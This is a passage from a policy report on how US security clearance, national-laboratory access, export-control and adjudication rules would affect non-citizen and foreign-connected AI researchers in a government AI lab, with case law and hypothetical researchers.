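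Section 2.6(b) of Clinton's order already allows an agency head or the agency's senior security official to make exceptions to the conditions on non-citizens' access, including releasability and the ten-year history, to further "substantial national security interests". This appears to be the only way the Chinese researcher in the example could see the Secret methods, but it may not work for a contractor's employee. The industrial security rule repeats the releasability condition for LAAs without a matching waiver in the same paragraph, so government lawyers would have to decide which text prevailed.

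Congress controls the ban on paying certain non-citizens, any citizenship requirements in a particular agency's laws, and the immigration law that determines who may work in the country and how soon they can naturalize. The Energy Department could amend its own rules that set prohibitions on non-citizens, including the one, reproduced by FindLaw, that makes them ineligible for permits to use Restricted Data. But the Restricted Data category and the basic controls on it come from the Atomic Energy Act, which only Congress can change.

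The quickest change would be for officials to classify less work, or classify it at a lower level, which they could do without changing any of these rules. If they marked a training method Secret instead of Top Secret, someone with an LAA could have access to it, and if they left it unclassified, no one would need a clearance to work on it. They could do this only where they honestly expected disclosure to cause less harm than the higher classification requires.

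### Whether to use the exceptions more widely

One argument for using the exceptions more widely is the number of experts the citizenship requirement excludes. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI warned that responding to an AI crisis would often require clearances, which would rule out the "significant portion" of AI experts in America who are not citizens. However, the clearance reforms in the paper's executive summary would mostly help citizens. They include faster processing, more flexible treatment of past drug use and more interim clearances, but non-citizens cannot receive interim access.

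Excluding noncitizens also protects less than it seems to when the government classifies work already under way. A Chinese researcher who helped develop a training method in 2025 would still know it after officials classified it in 2027. Removing that researcher from the project would protect only what the team discovered afterwards, and the lab would lose the researcher's help with that later work. The researcher might then go to work for a competitor, possibly a foreign one.

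The security case rests on governments' power over their own citizens. A foreign state can demand a citizen's cooperation by law, refuse to renew a passport or put pressure on relatives at home. Naturalized Americans can face some of the same pressure, but a non-citizen usually has fewer protections against it. The releasability condition addresses the problem without requiring the government to judge the researcher's character correctly. If the United States would willingly give the information to Britain, Britain gains little by pressuring a British researcher for it. Waiving the condition would leave the government relying on its investigation of the individual, which is least reliable for someone who recently lived in an uncooperative country.

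Granting more LAAs at the Secret level to citizens of close allies would therefore add little risk. The main burden would be the paperwork and keeping the holders separate from everything else on the project. This reasoning does not extend to Chinese citizens. People of Chinese origin were the largest foreign group in CSET's sample of leading researchers, and those who have not naturalized could get LAAs only if officials waived the condition that makes an LAA comparatively safe.

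## Rules for non-citizens outside classified work: laboratory access and export controls

Unclassified work does not require a clearance, but non-citizens in a government AI laboratory would still face two other sets of rules. The Energy Department decides which foreign nationals may enter its laboratories or use their computers, and export-control law restricts the release of sensitive technology to foreign persons anywhere in the country. Permanent residents do much better under both than under the clearance rules, but Chinese citizens on temporary visas do not.

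### How a foreign national gets into an Energy Department laboratory

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order dated March 31, sets the current procedure. It covers everyone who is not a US citizen or national, including permanent residents, and counts remote use of the department's information as access. A Canadian therefore needs approval whether they work on site or log in to a laboratory's computing cluster from Seattle. Naturalized Americans do not need approval, even if they have kept another nationality.

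The laboratory files a request that identifies the technology, the reason for access and the dates. Researchers supply a CV covering every job since they turned 18, with no gaps in the past ten years. People connected with a "country of risk" or a state sponsor of terrorism answer a longer questionnaire. For anyone from a country on the department's sensitive list, and for most work on sensitive subjects, counterintelligence staff first run an "indices check", asking other US agencies whether they hold information on the person. A US citizen must make the final decision. Approval in these cases lasts at most two years, compared with four in others, and never longer than the person's immigration status.

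Berkeley Lab (2026) advises managers to allow 60 days for the review of candidates from the sensitive countries and offers no way to speed it up. Candidates usually have a conditional job offer while they wait. Those invited to interview on site need separate approval for the visit. People from other countries can start work before the review is finished, though the lab may take about 21 days to prepare their paperwork. The lab repeats the review every two years, and employees who fail lose their jobs. Approval at Berkeley does not carry over to other laboratories.

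The order classifies foreign nationals by birthplace, citizenship and employer, and applies the strictest category that fits. This is stricter than the test for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which depends on current citizenship. The Chinese-born Canadian in the previous section, for example, would still go through the Energy Department's review for people from China. Becoming a US citizen would end the reviews.

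Much would depend on whether the department added frontier AI training to its Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which lists emerging technologies that the department wants to protect but no other rule controls. When someone from a country of risk requests access to a restricted technology on the list, the head of the department's local office must first agree to consider the request. The site must then explain how the access would benefit the United States, and an under secretary or a designee decides. A laboratory hiring dozens of Chinese-born non-citizens would need a separate decision for each of them, unless the under secretary approved the whole category.

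The order also bars a foreign national from a sensitive country from directly supervising a contractor's employee who holds a clearance, unless a senior official grants a two-year waiver. At a frontier lab, a permanent resident born in China might lead a team of 20 engineers. If the lab's work moved to a national laboratory and some of those engineers got clearances, the team leader would need a waiver to keep managing the cleared engineers, even on unclassified work.

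### The ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have a stricter rule, which Congress included in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 and moved to 10 U.S.C. § 6222 in December 2025. Since April 15, 2025, the rule has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from non-public areas that support the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The ban also covers weapons production plants and certain sites that support naval nuclear propulsion.

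The Secretary of Energy can waive it for an individual by certifying four things to Congress at least 30 days before admitting the person:

- Admission is in the national security interests of the United States.
- The person will not see any classified or restricted data.
- The department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks.
- The background review did not find any previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence organizations of the four countries.

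Under the second condition, a waiver could never allow a Chinese researcher to do classified AI work. Even for unclassified work, a laboratory would need to persuade the secretary to defend each hire to Congress individually, perhaps by name.

The law lets officials admit permanent residents. The department's 2026 order calls the ban absolute and omits this exception from the section describing the ban, but Los Alamos has applied the exception. LANSCE's *NDAA*, a notice to outside researchers from the laboratory's neutron science center, says that the ban does not affect green-card holders or dual US citizens. The Chinese permanent resident in the previous section, who could not see even Secret training methods, could therefore write unclassified software at Los Alamos if local officials approved, while a colleague on a work visa could not enter the building.

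Access can also depend on where within a site the work is done. A statement accompanying the law allows officials to partition certain facilities that do both weapons work and basic science, such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, according to Ambrose's *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (2024). The department might house an unclassified AI team in a separate building and admit Chinese visa holders there. But the exemption does not apply to a facility directly funded to carry out the NNSA's mission, so whether the team qualifies could depend on where its budget comes from.

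The ban affected few people. Zhang's *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders* (2025) describes a February 2025 hearing at which the director of Los Alamos said that about 100 citizens of the four countries worked there and that the number was falling. Livermore's director said that her laboratory had about 60 Chinese citizens who were not yet permanent residents. Los Alamos announced that it would withdraw physical and computer access from people it had already approved. Livermore had to exclude any of its 60 who had neither a green card nor a waiver by the deadline.

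There appears to be no reliable public account of how many people left Livermore, or of whether the laboratory dismissed them or moved them to other work. People who describe a purge there may be confusing Livermore with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (February 2026) reported that a NIST director had told staff about a retroactive three-year limit on non-citizens' time at the institute. Researchers were looking for new jobs, in some cases in other countries. The limit applied to non-citizens generally, so it would also affect researchers from allied countries, unlike the ban at the weapons laboratories.

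### The senators' letter on the Genesis Mission

Eleven Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright on January 13, 2026, to go much further and stop all 17 national laboratories from giving Chinese nationals access to any site, information or technology. They cited the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use the laboratories' expertise in the AI race with China. Senator Tom Cotton's office published the full letter in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026).

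According to the letter, the department approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to laboratory sites, information or technologies in fiscal 2024. These approvals gave no access to classified information and were not security clearances, which Chinese citizens cannot hold. But LatestLY's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reported that 3,200 people "received clearance to work at these labs". An approval may cover a short visit, or a remote login by someone who never enters the site, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many Chinese nationals the laboratories employ.

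A June 23 follow-up letter from Senators Cotton and Mike Lee, published by Lee's office (2026), listed approximately 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 cases of formal employment in fiscal 2025. These add up to 5,300, but the total does not show that access rose by two-thirds in a year, because the January figure left out permanent residents and the senators did not specify whether the June figures did too. One person may also appear in more than one category. The 2,100 employment cases are the most relevant to staffing because they suggest that the laboratories already depend on Chinese nationals for some of their unclassified work.

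The senators argued that better vetting would not solve the problem. They wrote that the department's counterintelligence office had more applicants than it could handle, that China hides people's affiliations, and that Beijing can compel even researchers with no government ties to hand over what they know. More counterintelligence staff could ease the capacity problem. The argument about compulsion is harder to answer, because it applies even to people with clean records. Its strength depends on how often compulsion leads to theft, and the letter contains no data on that.

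At a 2025 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, Senator Martin Heinrich countered that international students earn 60 percent of US doctorates in computer science. He wanted the Department of Energy to report on how it was carrying out recent security legislation before Congress wrote more. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the department's science laboratories in the first Trump administration, recommended extending the weapons-laboratory ban to all the department's laboratories.

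The order the department issued 11 weeks after the senators' January letter did not adopt their ban and kept case-by-case approval at most laboratories. Supporters have also tried legislation. Senators Cotton and Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025. In June 2026, Lee's office said that Democrats were blocking it in committee (*Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). A House version would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories and revoke existing approvals, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The energy secretary could waive the ban if the benefits outweighed the risks, but would have to inform Congress within 30 days.

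Such a ban would remove one of the main advantages of building a government AI laboratory at a site like Argonne, near Chicago. Argonne is not subject to the present ban and had a few hundred Chinese citizens in early 2025. The people excluded could still work at a private lab under export-control rules.

### The deemed-export rule and individual licenses

Export controls apply to private companies as well as national laboratories. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. Under this deemed-export rule, the employer needs a license if it would need one to send the same technology to that country.

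Each license application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will reach someone else. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work while the application is pending, and officials can attach conditions to an approval. Some exceptions let employers release certain technology to citizens of partner countries without a license, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals.

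The arms-export rules, called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, are stricter. They cover technical data about weapons and other military items. The State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so an employer can expect a refusal however strong the individual's case is.

| Person | Most Energy Department laboratories | NNSA areas of the weapons laboratories | Commerce-controlled technology | Arms-export technical data |
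|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized US citizen born in China | No foreign-national review | No foreign-national review | No license needed | No license needed |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Review | Review | No license needed | No license needed |
| Chinese citizen on a visa | Review | No entry without a waiver | Individual license | Policy of denial |
| British citizen on a visa | Review | Review | License, unless an exception applies | License |

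Most work at a frontier lab has not required any of these licenses. The Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of some model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The main difficulty has been that a model's output may be controlled. An employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive an answer that is controlled technology, and the lab would then have released it to that employee. Companies in most industries can find out which files are controlled before deciding who may open them, but an AI lab cannot always tell in advance whether an answer will be controlled, or whether it will fall under the Commerce or the arms-export rules.

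Just Security recommends keeping Chinese nationals out of tests designed to produce weapons-related answers but letting them use models for other work. A lab could do that without losing many researchers, because few of its staff run such tests. It would normally record the restrictions in a technology control plan. The approach only works while export controls cover particular outputs, because if they covered the model itself, every foreign person who used the model at work would need a license.

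### The June 2026 order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the government briefly controlled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. This was the closest thing so far to a test of separating a frontier lab's staff by nationality. Fable 5 was built on Mythos 5 and was available to the public, with safeguards to stop people from using it to find and exploit software flaws. Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organizations (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

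On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including those Anthropic employed in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Officials told the company they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that people could get similar help from other public models (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

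The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for specified exports. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies.

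Its legal basis was also disputed. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. But BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its source code or underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department didn't already have it. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

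Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled both models for all users. On June 26 Lutnick issued a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The partners included US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter exempted no one for Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access.

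The worldwide shutdown is weak evidence that a lab cannot separate its staff by nationality. The difficulty was that Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality. A lab has records of its employees' status and can block accounts accordingly, and Anthropic did cut off its foreign-person employees.

Blocking access to two finished models is also easier than reorganizing the work of building one. Researchers who lost Mythos 5 could still use other Claude models, such as Opus 4.8. In a classified training project, they might also lose access to code, experimental results and meetings. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of the letter, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could also need licenses. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought that applying the policy to every company might make frontier development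 illegal because so many foreigners work on the models. That would be true only if the government refused the licenses and the companies could not continue with their remaining staff. The June order did not show whether either would happen, because it lasted 18 days and the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 requirement after 14.

No public source appears to report how many Anthropic employees lost access, how long their projects were delayed or how many employees left as a result. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would drive many Chinese-born researchers back to China. The episode was probably too short to show whether a lasting ban would have that effect.

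Accounts of the order differ on whether it covered permanent residents. Mayer Brown describes it as applying to any "foreign person", a term that excludes green-card holders. Anthropic's announcement referred to "foreign national" employees, and Kahn wrote that the order covered the company's non-citizen staff. Both descriptions would ordinarily include permanent residents. The government had not published the letter when these accounts appeared. The letter relied on export-control law, so the legal term "foreign person" is the better guide, and permanent residents were probably exempt. Anthropic might still have cut off every non-citizen's access to the models to avoid the risk of penalties.

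The second letter let foreign employees return because they worked for an organization the department trusted. Published accounts do not suggest that officials assessed each employee individually, as they would for an ordinary deemed-export license. The same approach could help a government AI laboratory with its unclassified work, since one exemption for the whole staff would replace hundreds of applications. It would not satisfy the clearance rules, which require a decision about each person.

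Before the letter, administration officials had already considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, according to a report in the technology news outlet The Information cited by Just Security. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order. The June 30 withdrawal applied only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the department could still send a similar letter about any company's next model.

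## How foreign relatives, contacts and dual nationality are judged

Becoming a US citizen frees a researcher from export licenses and foreign-national reviews, but clearance applicants are still asked about relatives, property and colleagues abroad. The result depends heavily on the country. In several decisions published since 2025, applicants with close ties to India or Spain won clearances, while applicants whose parents lived in China or Hong Kong did not, despite clean records and strong ties to the United States.

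### The guidelines and the rule on doubt

Adjudicators throughout the executive branch, including at the Department of Energy, apply the 13 guidelines in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), or SEAD 4. A researcher would therefore face the same criteria at a weapons laboratory as at a defense contractor.

Each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that can mitigate it, but there is no scoring system. Under what SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept, the adjudicator weighs all reliable information about the applicant, good and bad, using nine factors such as the seriousness and recency of the conduct, the person's age at the time, the motive and the potential for coercion. Most of these factors suit misconduct better than family ties. Rehabilitation, for example, does not apply to having parents in Beijing.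 The adjudicator may grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, and must resolve any doubt against the applicant.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers ties that might divide a person's allegiance or expose the person to pressure. The conditions that raise a concern are:

- contact with a foreign relative, friend or professional associate that creates a heightened risk of exploitation or pressure
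- connections that could set the duty to protect information against a wish to help a foreign person or country
- failure to report a foreign association when required
- counterintelligence information pointing to an unacceptable risk
- sharing a home with someone who creates a heightened risk, whatever that person's citizenship
- substantial business, financial or property interests abroad
- unauthorized association with a suspected foreign intelligence agent
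- signs that foreigners are trying to make the person more vulnerable
- conduct, especially abroad, that leaves the person open to pressure

An applicant can answer these concerns by showing that, because of the country involved or the relatives' circumstances, the applicant is unlikely to be forced to choose between them and the United States, or that the applicant's ties to the United States are strong enough to resolve any conflict in its favor. Other mitigating conditions are contact that is both casual and infrequent, contact on government business or with official approval, prompt reporting, and foreign assets too small or routine to be used as leverage.

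Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns what the applicant has done. Applicants can raise concerns by applying for another citizenship, hiding a foreign passport, entering or leaving the United States on one, seeking a post in a foreign government or army, using foreign citizenship to protect assets in violation of US law, or taking steps to renounce US citizenship. Serving a foreign interest in a way that conflicts with American security is also a concern. These concerns may be mitigated if the foreign citizenship comes only from birth or parentage, if the applicant exercised foreign rights before naturalization, if the applicant is willing to renounce the foreign citizenship, if the activity was officially approved, or if the country poses little risk.

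### Dual citizenship since 2017

Guideline C used to be a serious obstacle for dual citizens. ClearanceJobs' *New Dual Citizenship Guideline Security Clearance Eligibility* (2017) describes the guideline's revision as the only major change from eight years of review. Under SEAD 4, holding a second citizenship or using the rights that come with it does not disqualify anyone unless officials can identify a conflict with US interests or an attempt at concealment.

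Since June 8, 2017, clearance holders in every agency have been able to keep their foreign passports. Before that, this policy covered only people seeking SCI access, according to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017). Clearance holders must disclose a foreign passport when required and use their American one at the US border.

The change did not affect concerns about relatives and property abroad, which fall under Guideline B. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, Harvey (2026) found that an applicant had overcome the foreign preference concern but denied the clearance because of foreign influence.

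### Reporting travel and contacts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), or SEAD 3, places a continuing duty to report on anyone who gets a clearance. Clearance holders must normally submit an itinerary and get approval before a personal trip abroad, and the agency can refuse if it judges the risk unacceptable. They must report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico within five business days afterward.

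Holders must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation, and any contact with foreign nationals in which they exchange personal information. They do not have to report limited or casual public contact. People with Top Secret or Q access must report more, including foreign bank accounts and property, direct involvement in a foreign business, voting in a foreign election, and sharing a home with a foreign national for more than 30 days.

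An industrial security rule that took effect in February 2021 extended these duties to contractors, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry* gave companies until August 2022 to start reporting travel. Clearance holders can lose their clearance for failing to report even a harmless trip or friendship.

### How a contested case works

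The best evidence of how officials apply the guidelines comes from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contractor cases and publishes its decisions without the applicants' names. A case begins when DCSA cannot approve a clearance and sends the applicant a statement of reasons. The applicant has 20 days to answer and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

The government needs only "substantial evidence" for its concern, which Jones quotes in *DOHA Hearings* as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". An applicant's own disclosure that their mother lives in Shanghai is usually enough. The applicant must then prove that a mitigating condition applies. Either side can appeal the decision to DOHA's Appeal Board.

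The applicant's burden of proof depends on the government of the foreign country involved. Judges describe the threshold for finding a "heightened risk" as low, and family ties to almost any country can meet it. If the country is hostile, the Appeal Board of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals requires applicants to meet a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. In *ISCR Case No. 24-00750* (2025), the Board named Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as hostile on the basis of federal statutes, and added that any country whose policies consistently threaten US security could qualify.

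### Applicants with parents in China

In July 2026, Judge Mark Harvey denied a clearance in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093* to a mechanical engineer whose background resembles that of many AI researchers. He came to the United States as a student in 2006, earned a doctorate there and became a citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters were also citizens. He owned a home in the United States and had no property, bank account or income in China. Colleagues praised him, and the judge called him "a great asset to the United States".

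The engineer's parents still lived in China. His mother had retired from the front desk of a local hospital. His father, a former clerk at a government agency, had suffered a stroke. He called or texted them once or twice a week, mostly about health, food and family.

Harvey rejected each possible defense. He thought China's intelligence activities and human rights record made it more likely that the engineer would be forced to choose between the parents and US secrets. His example was that Beijing could stop any pension the parents received. He found the engineer's ties to the United States strong but insufficient. The calls were too frequent to count as casual. The Appeal Board has treated contact every two or three months as frequent, and it also presumes that contact with immediate family is not casual.

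The parents' obscurity carries little weight, although the Chinese authorities might never have noticed them. The Appeal Board had already ruled, when it reversed a clearance granted to an applicant with ties to Taiwan, that obscurity is not a useful measure of risk. Calling home less often does not help either. In another 2026 decision that Harvey quotes, the Board discounted a family's reduction in calls because it was meant to improve the chances of a clearance. The son's loyalty was not in dispute, and Harvey wrote that the concern was how the risk to his parents could be used to coerce him.

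The engineer did win one point. His wife's parents were also Chinese citizens, but Harvey held that they no longer raised a concern because they had moved to the United States and become permanent residents. Where relatives live can therefore matter more than their nationality.

The Hong Kong case shows how strictly the Appeal Board enforces the standard. The applicant was 30 and had served eight years in the US military reserves. A judge had cleared him, partly because his parents held a form of British nationality and could leave Hong Kong for the United Kingdom. The Board reversed the decision, holding that a possible future move was irrelevant and that any assessment of Hong Kong had to take China into account. It also objected to an apartment his grandparents had given him, which was worth about $350,000, more than the $80,000 or so he had saved in the United States.

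Applicants with family in China have won clearances in the past. Bruce (2005), in *ISCR Case No. 04-02233*, cleared a man who had left China in 1991 and become a US citizen in 2001, although his parents and parents-in-law lived there. Metz (2006), in *ISCR Case No. 05-01583*, cleared another after he showed that none of his relatives were foreign agents or in a position to be used to pressure him. As late as 2016, an applicant with Chinese ties overcame concerns under both Guidelines B and C in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 14-05983*.

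A few cases cannot establish a trend, but the 2005 applicant's family ties in China were at least as extensive as those of the engineer who lost in 2026. New guidelines may explain part of the difference in outcome. The president approved them in December 2005, according to ClearanceJobs, about three months after Bruce's decision. Relations with China have also changed, and judges must assess the country as it is at the time of the decision. The official facts before Harvey included Beijing's plan to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That plan would make the argument against an AI researcher more direct than the one against a mechanical engineer.

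### Applicants with family and property in India

An applicant with ties to India faces a much easier test. In December 2025, Blazewick (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00284*, granted a clearance to a 53-year-old who had lived in the United States for almost 30 years. His mother-in-law and sister-in-law lived in India, and he had two bank accounts and two properties there, one of them unfinished. He admitted every allegation without explanation, did not ask for a hearing and never replied to the government's written case. He won because his life was centered in the United States, his relatives had no government ties, and he could afford to lose the property.

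An applicant can get a clearance even with a close relative in the Indian military. In *ISCR Case No. 19-00224*, Foreman (2019) cleared a systems analyst whose brother was an infantry colonel. The judge noted India's involvement in economic espionage and declined to find that a conflict of interest was unlikely. But he was satisfied that the analyst would choose the United States if a conflict arose, and he stressed that the brother was a combat soldier with no role in intelligence or advanced technology. An applicant whose brother worked at an Indian defense research laboratory would have a harder case.

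Money seems to matter more in the Indian cases than in the Chinese ones. In *ISCR Case No. 14-02277*, Harvey ruled against an applicant who had $2.5 million of property in India and $1.4 million in the United States. Harvey also denied a clearance to a man with $150,000 of property in India and $175,000 in the United States. But Harvey cleared an applicant whose financial ties to the United States were about four times those to India (*ISCR Case No. 15-04803*), and another for whom the ratio was about five to one (Harvey 2017, *ISCR Case No. 16-02199*).

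One judge decided all four cases, so differences in temperament between judges do not explain the pattern. Among other differences, both unsuccessful applicants had close contact with parents in India, while both successful applicants had spouses and children who were American citizens living in the United States. A parent's government pension does not appear to decide a case by itself, since one successful and one unsuccessful applicant each had a father who had retired from the Indian government.

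### What the denial figures cover

These decisions leave out everyone whom DCSA cleared without a statement of reasons, everyone who gave up before a decision, and everyone whose employer never sponsored an application because it feared a refusal. They are good evidence of how a judge will treat an applicant with parents in Beijing once the government objects, but not of how often the government objects.

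The available statistics vary enormously with the population they cover:

| Population | Result |
|---|---|
| Defense Department adjudication cases closed in fiscal 2021 | 0.22% denied or revoked |
| NSA clearance cases, 2014 | 9.2% denied |
| CIA clearance cases, 2014 | 6.5% denied |
| FBI clearance cases, 2014 | 0.1% denied |
| Contractor hearing decisions, March to October 2012 | about 64% denied |

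In *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, Jones calculated the first figure from 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 closed cases. The total includes decisions on employment suitability and building credentials, so the rate for clearances alone could differ. The agency figures come from a Federation of American Scientists summary of an official report. The report warns that agencies may count denials differently. The last row combines figures from a reader's comment on ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denial*. The comment quotes a review of 500 decisions in which judges cleared 32 percent of people who represented themselves and 51 percent of those with a lawyer.

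Breakdowns of clearance cases by guideline are old. For 2014, Dice's *Why You're Rejected for Security Clearances* (2015) lists 752 applicants flagged for financial problems, 312 for personal conduct, 192 for foreign preference and 111 for drugs. It does not separately list foreign influence, the guideline that matters most to naturalized researchers, and its foreign preference count predates the 2017 change. For some guidelines, it also gives the share of flagged applicants who lost, which ranges from 56 percent for outside activities to 83 percent for sexual misconduct. No published denial rate appears to exist for applicants with relatives in any particular country, including China.

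### Three hypothetical researchers

Suppose a 35-year-old came to the United States from Beijing for a doctorate in 2014, became a US citizen in 2025 and now trains models at a frontier lab. Her parents, retired from a state university, live in Beijing, and she calls them every week. She has no property there. Guideline C should not be a problem, because China does not let its citizens keep their nationality after naturalizing elsewhere. Under Guideline B, her case is weaker than that of the engineer who lost in July 2026, because he had been in the United States longer and had three American children. If DCSA objected and she went to a hearing, she would probably lose.

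Her prospects would improve greatly if her parents moved to the United States. Otherwise, her best hope might be one of the exceptions in SEAD 4. An agency can attach conditions to a clearance, such as extra monitoring or restricted access, when the applicant has partly resolved a concern. It can also waive a serious concern if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the risk. An agency short of people who can train frontier models could argue that her skills meet that test. But those skills would also make her a more attractive target. Harvey noted in the engineer's case that foreign nations would be interested in his research.

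A second researcher, a citizen since 2021, has parents and a sister in Bangalore and owns an apartment there worth $300,000. He also has $400,000 of equity in a California house and $2 million of vested company shares. He resembles the applicants who won, because he has eight times as much wealth in the United States as in India and no relatives in government. High pay at frontier labs therefore helps Indian-born staff, a perhaps unintended effect of the guidelines.

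He could lose if he had instead joined the lab last year, rented his home and had only $100,000 in savings, because most of his wealth would then be in Bangalore. It is also unclear how much weight a judge would give to shares in a private company that he could not yet sell. He could offer to sell the apartment, as the analyst with the brother in the Indian Army did, although the analyst also had far larger assets in the United States.

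The third researcher is a dual US-French citizen who owns 1 percent of a Paris startup and advises it for a few hours a month. Her French passport is no longer a problem if she discloses it. She would have to explain the shares under Guideline B and the advisory work under Guideline L, which covers outside activities that conflict with security duties.

A June 2026 case suggests that the French-American researcher would probably succeed. Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, cleared a Spanish-born professor of semiconductor technology who kept his Spanish passport and visited his parents in Spain about twice a year. He had advised two Spanish companies with public funding, one of which gave him a 0.5 percent stake, and had served on the boards of Spanish government research institutes. The government introduced no evidence about Spain. By the time of the decision, he had disclosed the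 roles and resigned from two of the boards, including one he had offered to leave when he testified. The researcher could do the same with her advisory work. A large holding in a direct competitor of the American laboratory, or Chinese investors in the startup, would make her position worse.

### Features of an AI career that raise questions

The Spanish professor's case also bears on ordinary professional contacts, because the allegations included companies he had founded with two former doctoral students whom the government described as Chinese nationals. He had visited China two or three times for scientific conferences, most recently in 2019. He still got the clearance, but by then one student had left their company and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second company from 30 percent to 5 percent. A researcher who still ran a startup with a Chinese partner could not count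 on the same result.

Co-authors are a more common issue. Guideline B covers professional associates as well as relatives, and the clearance questionnaire asks about foreigners to whom the applicant is bound by "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". Sharing a byline with 40 people, most of whom the applicant has never met, is unlikely to create such a bond, but the applicant probably has one with a former adviser in Beijing who still writes papers with them. Researchers with long publication records may need to sort through years of collaborations to decide whom to list, and an honest omission can look like concealment.

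An offer from a foreign talent program is more serious. These programs recruit scientists to work in or for another country, and the official facts in the July 2026 case included talent recruitment among the means by which China acquires technology. Accepting a post could raise concerns under Guidelines B, C and L. Someone who only received an unsolicited email should be able to explain it, but anyone who already held a clearance would have to report an attempt to obtain protected information.

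Shares in an American company can raise a concern if the company has foreign investors. Guideline B applies to substantial interests in any "foreign-owned or foreign-operated business", so the concern depends largely on whether those investors own or control the company or hold only a small stake. A researcher with shares in several startups would need to know who else had invested in them.

Guideline L lists as a concern unpaid work for any organization, foreign or domestic, that discusses or publishes material on protected technology. Read literally, that could include routine academic service, such as reviewing papers for a machine-learning conference or advising a think tank. A security office can resolve the concern by finding that the work doesn't conflict with the person's duties, so the likely result is more paperwork and delay but few refusals. Once cleared, a researcher would need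 approval for personal trips to conferences abroad and would follow the agency's own rules for official trips.

### Recent drug use

Drug use can keep out researchers with no foreign ties. Guideline H covers the illegal use of controlled substances, which federal law defines, and the misuse of prescription drugs. Someone who buys marijuana legally under California law may therefore still be an unlawful user for clearance purposes, as may someone who takes a friend's prescription stimulants.

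A 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment prohibits agencies from granting or renewing a clearance for a current unlawful user of a controlled substance or an addict, and SEAD 4 does not allow a waiver. A laboratory director could seek an exception for an engineer with parents in Beijing, but not for one who is still using drugs unlawfully.

SEAD 4 sets no minimum period of abstinence from drugs. Adjudicators judge past use by how long ago and how often it occurred, whether the person has changed habits and associates, and whether the person will sign a statement promising to abstain and accepting that any relapse is grounds for losing the clearance. Using drugs while holding a clearance and intending to continue using them are separate concerns. Lying about drug use usually makes matters worse, because refusing to answer truthfully normally leads to a denial under the personal conduct guideline.

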